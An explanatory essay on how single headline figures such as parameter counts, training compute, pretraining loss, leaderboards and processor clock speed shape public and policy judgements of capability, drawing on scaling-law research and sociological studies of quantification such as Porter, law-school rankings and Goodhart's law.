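# How headline numbers distort public and policy understanding of AI capability

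## What parameter counts, compute figures and loss measure

Public descriptions of an AI system tend to lead with one large number: how many parameters the model has, how many operations went into training it, or what the training cost. People use this headline number as a proxy for the system's capability, which is harder to measure. In April 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, criticised the most popular of these figures at an event at MIT. "I think there's been way too much focus on parameter count," he said, according to VentureBeat, which cited TechCrunch. He compared it to "the gigahertz race in chips in the 1990s and 2000s", when chipmakers sold processors on their clock speed. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, Altman added that the clock speed of a smartphone chip hardly matters today, though such chips are far more powerful than the old ones.

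Altman thought parameter counts might well keep rising, but that the thing to watch was capability, whether it came from one large model or several small ones working together. There was also a commercial motive for this view. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) pointed out that very large models had become very expensive, with GPT-4's training reportedly costing $100 million. The comparison with chips still raises the question of when a number that engineers can count tracks what a system can do, and what happens to the buyers, investors and legislators who keep using that number after it no longer does. The answer depends on what each figure measures.

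### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces probabilities for what comes next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function, mostly the strengths of connections between simple units. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) compares them to knobs that are turned during training until the predictions improve. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. In some newer designs, the model uses only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, on any given piece of text. Extra parameters let a model capture more complicated patterns, but a model with too many for its data may memorise the examples and do badly on anything new.

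Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to split a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. A different tokenizer would give a different count for the same pages.

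The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is an amount, like kilometres, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of the hardware, like kilometres per hour. Papers often write "FLOPS" for either. Counts of FLOP can also differ, because some software counts a combined multiply-and-add as one operation where others count two, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the most widely used database of such estimates, counts two.

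A model uses compute in pretraining, post-training and inference. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then prepares it for particular tasks and shapes its conduct, partly with worked examples (fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the finished model for users. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, excludes inference. Yet inference made up 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning workloads, according to a 2019 Nvidia estimate cited in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021).

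### Two ways to estimate training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This requires two calculations at each layer: how the error depends on the parameters, and how it depends on the signals coming into the layer. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

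For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion training tokens gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, lists 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

The formula leaves out some computation, including part of the attention mechanism, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. Brown and colleagues put attention at under 10 percent of the total for the models they compared, but its share grows with the length of the context. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, the omitted part would stop being negligible for a model as wide as GPT-3 if it trained on passages longer than about 147,000 tokens. GPT-3 trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N has to be the number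 of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) follows that convention in its figure of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

In post-training, fine-tuning on examples takes the same 6 operations per parameter per token as pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a figure of 8 operations per parameter for each token written, or 10 if a reference copy of the model also scores the answers. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so two accurate figures for "training compute" may cover different stages.

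The other method starts from the machines:

compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

Chips never run at their advertised peak for long, because they have to wait for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent of peak as typical for large training runs. GPT-3's V100 chips had a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, but OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion, about 20 percent. Patterson and colleagues put the training time at 14.8 days, which they calculated from the total compute in OpenAI's paper and a count of 10,000 chips from an Nvidia press release. Multiplying the chips, speed and days therefore just gives back OpenAI's total of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP and doesn't independently confirm the formula.

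The example mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the last term, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. An outsider who knew the chips used and the days of training, but assumed the 30 percent that Epoch AI suggests for language models, would have estimated 4.8 × 10^23, one and a half times the true figure. The precision of the arithmetic also matters, because a chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Where Epoch AI had enough information to apply both methods to the same model, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It prefers counting operations because that method does not require guessing the share of peak speed.

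Outsiders often lack the information to calculate a model's training compute precisely. Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database a margin of error: a factor of 3 either way if it is confident in the value, 10 if it considers the value likely, and 31 if it considers it speculative. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Developers know their own runs far more precisely, which matters for laws that attach duties to a fixed amount of compute. But better records don't settle which runs to count. Epoch AI excludes trial runs before the final one, and Patterson and colleagues mention a project in which exploration used about as much compute as the final training.

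### Loss and the scaling laws

Parameters and compute describe what goes into a model. Pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, is the most direct measure of what pretraining has achieved. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An average loss of 2 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens, since e² is roughly 7.4. Researchers call this number perplexity, so they also call the loss log-perplexity.

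Loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text. If a model's total loss on a passage is 420, its average loss per token is 3.0 when the tokenizer splits the passage into 140 tokens and 2.5 when it splits it into 168, even though the model predicts the passage equally well in both cases. Two developers' figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same test text and either used the same tokenizer or converted their figures to a common unit.

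Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a large number of models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute grow, provided that the other two do not hold it back. These regularities are the scaling laws. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. For compute, the fitted relation was

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general point, large multiplications of compute can buy only modest reductions in loss, and the curve is a local empirical fit, with slopes that differ from one experimental setting to another. It also has to flatten somewhere, because language is never perfectly predictable.

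Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 300 times GPT-3's compute, which on the 2020 curve would lower the loss by only a quarter. People who have used both generations of model would describe a much larger difference in ability.

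The scaling laws gave people a good reason to care about model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected loss only slightly. Brown and colleagues then trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the average score across 42 benchmarks (standard tests) rose with size. They cautioned that this average was not a rigorous benchmark, and even the largest model struggled on some tests of reasoning about text. Still, parameter count was a fairly good guide to how the models in that family ranked.

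They could do so because the eight models differed mainly in parameter count. All were trained on 300 billion tokens by much the same method, so compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute on parameters. By their fit, ten times more compute called for a model about 5.4 times larger and less than twice the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann, corrected this advice by recalculating the best split between parameters and data for a range of compute levels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the original error to extrapolation from early stages of training, which made large models trained on little data look better than they were. It gives the corrected rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.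 By that rule, OpenAI would have done better to use the same compute on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival company Cohere, interpreted Altman's remarks the same way, telling VentureBeat that "we may have made models larger than necessary".

Even the 20-to-1 rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. A company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. UberWeb estimates that this training took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than GPT-3 took, although GPT-3 has about 100 times as many parameters.

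### From inputs to outcomes

Money, parameters and compute are inputs. Loss is an intermediate measure, and the outcomes are test scores, useful work and harm. Inferring an outcome from an input takes several steps, some more reliable than others.

How much compute a budget buys depends on the price of chips and time, and on how well the engineers use the hardware. Of the steps from spending to capability, the one from compute to loss is the best supported, but only while the training recipe stays the same. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so the same 10^24 FLOP can produce a better model in a later year.

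Loss is more loosely related to test scores. Brown and colleagues noted that loss correlates well with performance on many tasks, which is a fair summary for pretrained models of one type. But pretraining loss is fixed when pretraining ends, while a model's scores can still rise through post-training or by letting the model use more computing power to generate each answer. Epoch AI finds that compute predicts benchmark scores within a family of models, and less well, though still usefully, across families with different data and training. Where a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can use this relationship to estimate training compute from the scores. It tells researchers to exclude those estimates from any study of how compute relates to scores, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

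Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so some researchers combine many. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index merges results from 41 benchmarks into one general scale. It uses a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams, and it gives a higher value to a model that does well on harder tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the units are arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number".

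An index of test scores measures capability much more directly than a parameter count does, but it is still an imperfect measure of useful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap". In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Harm is even harder to infer from headline figures because it depends on who can access the model, what they want from it and which safeguards are in place, and N, D and C measure none of these.

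## Why single numbers gain authority and change behaviour

People who build language models know that parameters, compute and test scores only roughly indicate how useful a model is, yet single figures are still common in advertisements, news reports and statutes. Long before language models existed, historians and sociologists studied the reliance on such figures in dam building, accountancy and university rankings. They argue that people often treat a number as authoritative because it lets them avoid arguments.

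### Numbers as a defence against distrust

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professions rely most on strict rules of calculation when they are weak or distrusted. He restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), where his simplest example is income tax. A tax office could ask citizens to pay what they think is fair, or employ wise accountants to decide what each person owes. Porter accepts that the accountants might do better than the rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the law sets a formula, taxpayers look for loopholes, and the authorities write more rules to close them.

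In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures often mislead without an expert to interpret them. They wanted regulators to leave room for professional judgement, and they largely lost. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard accounts, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Porter sees this as a sign of the profession's weakness, because he defines an elite as people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest.

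The US Army Corps of Engineers provides his fullest example. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted dams and waterways for their own districts, so they did not check its calculations closely. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. With more money now at stake, electricity companies, which opposed public dams, and railways, which opposed canals, began sending representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps's traffic forecasts and interest rates.

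The Corps also had a rival inside the government, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. The agencies counted benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. Officials concluded that only a uniform method of counting benefits could prevent another such fight, although the agencies would lose some of their independence.

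The pressure is easy to see in these cases, so they show that distrust can produce rules of calculation, but not how often it does. Porter also grants that accountants would use numbers anyway, since they deal in money, so his explanation covers only their dependence on a small set of standard ones. The rules still required judgement. Someone had to decide which benefits of a dam to count and what interest rate to apply, and a reader who saw only the final ratio would not see those decisions.

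Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance". Within a small group of specialists, people can rely on each other's skill and reputation, but strangers need something they can use without knowing who produced it. An engineer at an AI company can form an opinion of a new model by using it for a week, but legislators need a reason they can defend in public. If a regulator's staff simply named the models they considered dangerous, each developer would ask why they had picked its model and not a rival's. With a threshold based on training compute, the staff can give an answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the developer. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, notes that numbers commonly mark the line between what people accept as safe and what they believe to be dangerous. A number can help regulators defend such a line even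 if it is a poor guide to where the line should be.

### Putting unlike things on one scale

Before the Corps could compare costs with benefits, it had to express crops, barge traffic and undamaged houses in dollars. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. It turns differences of kind into differences of amount, so that two million dollars' worth of flood protection is less than three million dollars' worth of irrigation. This makes a hard choice manageable by leaving out whatever the metric cannot measure.

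Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power and discuss what is at stake when someone calls a thing incommensurable. Espeland described one such case in *The Struggle for Water* (1998), her study of the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. Planners could put a price on the land, but the Yavapai replied that no price could express what it meant to them. The government eventually chose a plan without the dam.

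Language models have different strengths. One may write good code and poor Polish, and another the reverse. The Epoch Capabilities Index places both on one scale, using a statistical method to determine how much weight each test gets. A parameter count also places them on one scale, and it is convenient because it leaves out everything the models can do, so nobody has to test them.

### What law schools did about their rankings

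A common scale can also change the things it measures. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Espeland and Michael Sauder, examined how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. Reactivity means that people change what they do because someone is measuring them. Reputation surveys made up 40 percent of a school's score, and most of the rest came from admissions selectivity, graduates' employment and spending. Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than a hundred administrators and teachers, visited schools, and studied admissions statistics.

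They named two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking helps create the differences it shows. Many schools had almost the same score, but applicants treated a gap of a few places as meaningful. Strong applicants chose the higher-ranked school, which then had better students the following year. The reputation surveys had a similar effect, because they asked lawyers and academics to rate well over a hundred schools. Respondents hardly knew most of them, and last year's rank was an obvious guide. University leaders also considered rank when dividing up money.

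The other mechanism is commensuration, or measuring different things on one scale, which changes what people pay attention to. A school that taught working adults in the evening, or trained lawyers for a poor region, did a different job from Yale, but a single ranking treated it as a much worse school of the same kind. Staff who had judged their school by its own purpose now had to explain its position on a scale that ignored that purpose.

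Many schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores on the law school admission test. They mailed expensive brochures to the people who filled in the reputation surveys. Some placed applicants with lower scores in part-time programmes, where the ranking formula didn't count their scores. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs around the date when the ranking counted employment. Careers staff spent time tracing graduates to record their jobs, which left less time to advise students who were still looking. When U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the reporting rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm, schools looked for other ways to improve their rank.

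*Rating the Rankings*, published in Contexts, reported that most educators criticised the rankings' methods and resented their influence but could not safely ignore them. Interviews alone can't separate the effect of a ranking from that of a general rise in competition among schools, which might have shifted scholarships towards high scorers anyway. But it is much harder to explain why a school would hire its own graduates around the counting date unless it was reacting to the formula. A 2006 statistical study by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster also found that changes in rank affected the number and quality of a school's later applicants.

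AI developers react to their own rankings. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 100 publications on the shortcomings of AI tests. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles. It also describes how benchmarks influence the way developers train and fine-tune models. The review includes only works whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so it is a better guide to how these tests can fail than to how often they do.

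### The laws of Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Writers often use "Goodhart's law" for any case in which pressure on a measure makes it unreliable. The name covers at least three different claims, made by an economist, a psychologist and an anthropologist.

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, argued in his writing on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Economists had found a fairly stable relationship in Britain between the stock of money, interest rates and incomes, and officials hoped to steer the economy with it. The relationship broke down as the policy changed and banks and borrowers adapted. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the old pattern reflected how people behaved when the authorities were not using it to set policy.

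In a 1976 essay on how governments evaluate social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was an educational experiment in Texarkana, where a contractor whose pay depended on pupils' test results taught them the answers to test questions. Another was the proportion of crimes that police solve. Officers could improve it by offering a captured burglar lenient treatment for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This damaged the justice system as well as the statistics, because a burglar who admitted to more crimes might receive a lighter punishment.

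The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more students and employers expect everyone to get one, the less it distinguishes between students, even if they all earned it honestly.

A legal limit on training compute could run into all of these problems. If developers responded by finding ways to get more capability from fewer operations, the old relationship between compute and capability would weaken. Some of that change would happen anyway as methods improved, and Goodhart's law covers only the part caused by the pressure of the limit. If a company left some of its training out of the count, or skipped useful safety training to stay under the limit, that would be the kind of distortion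 Campbell described. If many models of very different ability were trained with just under the permitted compute, the figure would no longer distinguish between them, which was Strathern's concern. Chipmakers have already designed products to fit just inside export limits. These laws give legislators good reason to expect a threshold to become less useful over time, but no way to estimate how quickly.

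### How a figure loses its caveats

Numbers can mislead even when nobody is trying to improve them. For her book *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international indicators on violence against women, human trafficking and human rights were made. She attended meetings where experts argued over what to count and how. Surveys of violence, for example, need a list of acts that an interviewer can ask about in any country, and the list can miss what a woman in a particular place considers the worst part of her treatment. The people who made the indicators knew about many of these problems.

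Merry argued that knowledge of how an indicator was made is lost as the indicator passes from its makers to its users. A ministry, newspaper or campaign receives a percentage or a rank, while the debates behind it remain in technical notes. For example, the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking sorts countries into tiers. A reader can see at once that a country has fallen a tier, but would need much more time and expertise to find out how officials compared its laws, prosecutions and care for victims with those of other countries.

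Estimates of training compute can lose their margins of error as people copy them. If someone puts only Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 on a slide, leaving out its very wide margin of error, the next person to copy the number can't tell from the slide that there was one. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because a slide has room for one number and people remember the number.

### Choosing by specifications

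Most users of Merry's indicators had no easy way to check them. In *Specification Seeking*, Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009) ran five studies on how specifications, such as a camera's megapixels or the number of airbags in a massage chair, affect what consumers prefer when they can judge the product for themselves.

*Dazzled by digits* (2008) describes a camera experiment with 112 students, who were recruited at a Chinese university, according to PCR's *Study*, a trade-press report. The students chose between camera A, which took sharper pictures, and camera B, which took more vivid ones. They saw a sample from each and were told that they would never print a photo larger than the sample. Time's *Swaying Shoppers* reports that 26 percent chose A when they had only the pictures and descriptions, compared with 75 percent in a group that was also told that A had 4 megapixels and B had 2.

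A third version gave the resolution as the number of dots along the picture's diagonal, which was 2,900 for camera A. Doubling the total number of dots increases the number along the diagonal by only about 41 percent, so the difference between the same two cameras looked smaller. In this version, 51 percent chose A. If the researchers divided the 112 students evenly among the three versions, each group had about 37 people. The jump from 26 to 75 percent is then nearly five times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. The drop from 75 to 51 percent is only about twice its standard error, so the effect of changing the unit is less certain than the effect of giving a number at all.

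The students who changed their minds may have had good reason, since a specification can contain useful information that a sample photo doesn't. Hsee and colleagues addressed this objection by having people produce the specifications themselves. In an experiment with two towels, one softer and one better-looking, 57 percent preferred the softer towel. Another group first drew a circle for each towel, larger for greater softness, and estimated its area. In that group, 83 percent chose the softer one. The researchers said such specifications "carried no additional information beyond what the experience conveyed", according to the University of Chicago's press release *We've got your number* (2008). But drawing the circles may also have made people think harder about softness, which could explain part of the shift.

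According to the release, participants chose the products with higher specifications but didn't necessarily like them more afterwards. This suggests that sales don't prove a specification matters. The finding is a limited guide to AI, because a shopper can feel a towel in a few seconds, but nobody can judge a language model's reliability that quickly. Relying on a number is more reasonable when people have so little direct experience to go on, provided that the number measures the right thing.

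### How computer scientists use leaderboards

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public tables that rank language models. Some leaderboards use scores on fixed tests, and others, such as Chatbot Arena, use votes by people who compare models' answers. Three of the researchers worked on language processing, and the other five worked in areas including human–computer interaction, systems and privacy.

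Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids. Seven knew that companies could tune a model to do well on a fixed test. One mentioned Meta, which tried many private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 and submitted a version that differed substantially from the public one. Participants treated a high rank as a reason to try a model, then tested it on their own work. One described the ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space". All eight doubted that any model was best for everything, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks.

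The paradox is less clear in the study's counts than in its title. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before taking part, and the interviewer showed participants examples of them. Only three described using rankings to filter their choices, while seven named recommendations from peers as their main way of choosing a model. All eight were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts, and Sadeghi and colleagues do not claim that the results generalise.

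Rankings had more influence where other people enforced them. All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the highest-scoring models. One also described reviewers asking why a study had not used a larger model, when the researchers couldn't afford the computing. Like the law schools, people can privately doubt a number and still have to satisfy someone who asks for it.

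Sadeghi and colleagues found little earlier research on how computer scientists use leaderboards in everyday work. They interviewed only researchers, so their study does not show how journalists, legislators or ordinary users read figures about AI. Some outsiders may need more help than the researchers did, and even one of the researchers did not know what a score of 68 or 72 percent would mean on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

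### What the numbers are good for

People who don't use a crude number rarely have careful expert judgement to rely on instead. The researchers who didn't consult leaderboards relied on well-known brands, suppliers' documentation and word of mouth. One used ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. A ranking with known faults could well be better than that, especially for somebody without knowledgeable colleagues to ask. A law school ranking could well help an applicant with no lawyers in the family in the same way.

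Rules of calculation can also limit favouritism. Before the Corps of Engineers had to defend its benefit figures in detail, it worked within a system of political patronage, and the congressmen who wanted its projects gave it little scrutiny. Porter records that the electricity companies and railways won few of their disputes with the Corps, but their questions made it hard for the Corps to keep relying on its own discretion. They could question its sampling methods, forecasts and interest rates, which were much easier to challenge than an official's statement that a dam would be good for the region.

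Outsiders can check some AI figures too. OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to confirm its training compute, which nobody can do for a company's statement that its model is powerful. But outsiders can use a number to scrutinise a decision only when whoever produced the number publishes what went into it and someone has a reason to look. The railways had money at stake and could afford to send experts to Washington.

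Common measures also let people notice patterns that no individual case would reveal. Statistics on child labour and the gap between men's and women's wages helped put those subjects on the political agenda, though the people most affected had little power to do so themselves. For a regulator facing a large number of AI models, a cheap measure that picks out a few for closer study could be worth having even if it selected some models that didn't need study and missed some that did. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to the models it selects and to the ones it misses.

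### When a figure becomes symbolic

A figure is symbolic when people act on it without asking what it counts. It can still be accurate, and an engineer may use the same figure as a measurement. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters. A customer who wants it because that number is large, and wouldn't care whether the advertisement counted all the parameters or only the active ones, is using the figure symbolically. Shoppers did the same when they picked a computer by its processor's clock speed without wondering how much work the chip did in each cycle.

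The researchers who used a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist and then ran their own tests were not treating ranks as symbols. But participants in the towel experiment had made up the numbers themselves and knew exactly what they stood for, and the numbers still seem to have affected their choices. Knowing what a figure counts therefore does not guarantee that someone will give it the right weight.

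Laws need a slightly different test of whether a number is a measurement or a symbol, because officials are supposed to apply a threshold without reconsidering it in each case, which is part of what makes a rule impartial. A compute threshold can work as a real measurement if its drafters asked how training compute related to the danger that worried them, and if someone is responsible for reviewing that relationship as the technology changes. It becomes symbolic when officials keep enforcing it after the relationship has weakened and nobody is responsible for checking.

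## Processor clock speed, 1995 to 2006

The gigahertz race that Altman compared with parameter counts lasted from about 1995 to 2005. In those years Intel, the largest maker of personal computer processors, advertised its chips mainly by clock speed. The number was accurate and worked well for ranking chips of the same design, but buyers also used it to compare chips of different designs, and those comparisons could be badly wrong. This mistake became known as the megahertz myth.

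### What the clock counts

A processor works in steps, timed by a steady electrical signal. Each tick of the signal is a cycle, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second, so a 1 GHz chip goes through a billion cycles a second. The time a program takes also depends on two other quantities:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock rate

An instruction is a single command, such as adding two numbers. The number of instructions depends on the program, the commands built into the chip, and the compiler (the software that translates a programmer's code into those commands). Cycles per instruction is an average that depends mostly on the chip's design and how long it waits for memory. A program of 10 billion instructions takes 15 seconds on a 1 GHz chip that averages 1.5 cycles per instruction, the same time as on a 1.5 GHz chip that averages 2.25.

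People were already mistaking clock speed for overall speed in the early 1980s, when the IBM PC ran at 4.77 MHz and the Apple II at about 1 MHz. Loading a number took the Apple's processor 2 cycles and the IBM's at least 4. The IBM was therefore at most 2.4 times as fast at this step, although its clock was nearly five times as fast.

Two chips of the same design use identical instructions and take nearly the same number of cycles to run each one, so they differ mainly in clock speed. In June 2000, someone choosing between the 633 and 700 MHz versions of Intel's cheap Celeron chip could safely assume that the 700 was faster. The gain was probably smaller than the 11 percent difference in clock speed, because both chips exchanged data with the rest of the computer at 66 MHz, and a faster processor spends more of its cycles waiting. Parameter count worked for ranking the eight GPT-3 models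 because they also shared a design.

### How the Pentium 4 reached its clock speed

A processor handles each instruction in stages. It fetches the instruction, decodes it, finds the data, does the arithmetic and stores the result. These stages form a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. At every clock tick, each instruction moves forward one stage and a new one enters. A tick has to be long enough for the slowest stage to finish, so the clock can run faster if designers divide the same work into more, smaller stages.

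Intel launched the Pentium 4 at 1.5 GHz in November 2000. Intel engineers Hinton, Sager and colleagues described the design in a 2001 paper, *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*. The main pipeline had 20 stages, up from 10 in the Pentium III. Intel aimed for a clock more than 1.6 times as fast on the same manufacturing process. Doubling the stages didn't double the clock speed because each stage needs a little time to pass on its result, and that time doesn't shrink as the stages get shorter.

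A longer pipeline does less work per cycle because it takes longer to refill. Programs constantly reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a result the processor has not yet calculated. The processor predicts which instruction comes next and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the half-finished instructions and restarts from the correct one, which wastes about 10 cycles in the shorter pipeline and 20 in the longer one.

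Suppose a chip otherwise completes one instruction per cycle but mispredicts a branch once in every 50 instructions, losing one cycle per pipeline stage each time. It then averages 1.2 cycles per instruction with 10 stages and 1.4 with 20. If the 20-stage version runs at 1.6 times the clock speed, it does 1.37 times as much work per second. Waiting for memory also takes more cycles when each cycle is shorter. Hinton and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a 50 percent higher frequency might bring only 30 percent more performance. They accepted the loss per cycle because the chip was still faster overall.

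Their own tests of a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 against a 1 GHz Pentium III show how much the clock overstated the gain. Dividing the relative speed by 1.5 gives the relative work per cycle:

| Task | Pentium 4 speed (Pentium III = 1) | Work per cycle (Pentium III = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content-creation software | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Standard integer programs | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
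| 3D games | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Standard floating-point programs | 1.75 | 1.17 |

The Pentium 4 won every test, but on six of the seven its lead was smaller than the 50 percent difference in clock speed. Its lead was larger than that on floating-point programs, which work with fractions and often move a lot of data. A faster connection to memory probably helped there. When a reporter asked Intel's Albert Yu whether a Pentium III would beat a Pentium 4 at the same clock speed, he replied, "It's technically correct, but it's artificial" (quoted in Harris, 2006, *Marketing blunders of our time*). Yu had a point, since the new design was meant to run at speeds the old one couldn't reach.

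### Apple's demonstration

Apple's computers used the PowerPC G4, a line of chips that had run into American export limits two years earlier under a different measure of speed. On 18 July 2001, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, showed an audience in New York an 867 MHz G4 finishing a task in 45 seconds. A 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 took 82 seconds. Multiplying each time by the clock rate gives the number of cycles:

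- G4: 45 × 867 million = 39 billion
- Pentium 4: 82 × 1.7 billion = 139 billion

The G4 used about 28 percent as many cycles as the Pentium. Jobs called the belief that the Pentium should have won "the megahertz myth", and his hardware chief, Jon Rubinstein, explained how a shorter pipeline could make up for a slower clock.

Pipeline length can't account for most of that gap. In Intel's tests, the Pentium 4 did at least three quarters as much work per cycle as the Pentium III, but in Apple's onstage demonstration it needed 3.6 times as many cycles as the G4. The Pentium 4 and G4 also used different instruction sets, so the same task could take a different number of instructions on each. Apple chose an image-editing task, which was particularly well suited to the G4's special instructions for processing several numbers at once.

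Apple (2001) claimed in a press release that its dual 800 MHz model ran professional applications such as Photoshop up to 83 percent faster than a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. The only detail in the footnote was that the comparison used common operations in Photoshop 6.0. When Apple made similar claims in January 2002, *New PowerMacs* (2002), a post on the blog USS Clueless, complained that the company had disclosed neither the test nor the PC's configuration. The blogger suspected Apple of using a version of Photoshop that ran badly on Intel chips, though a corrected version was available.

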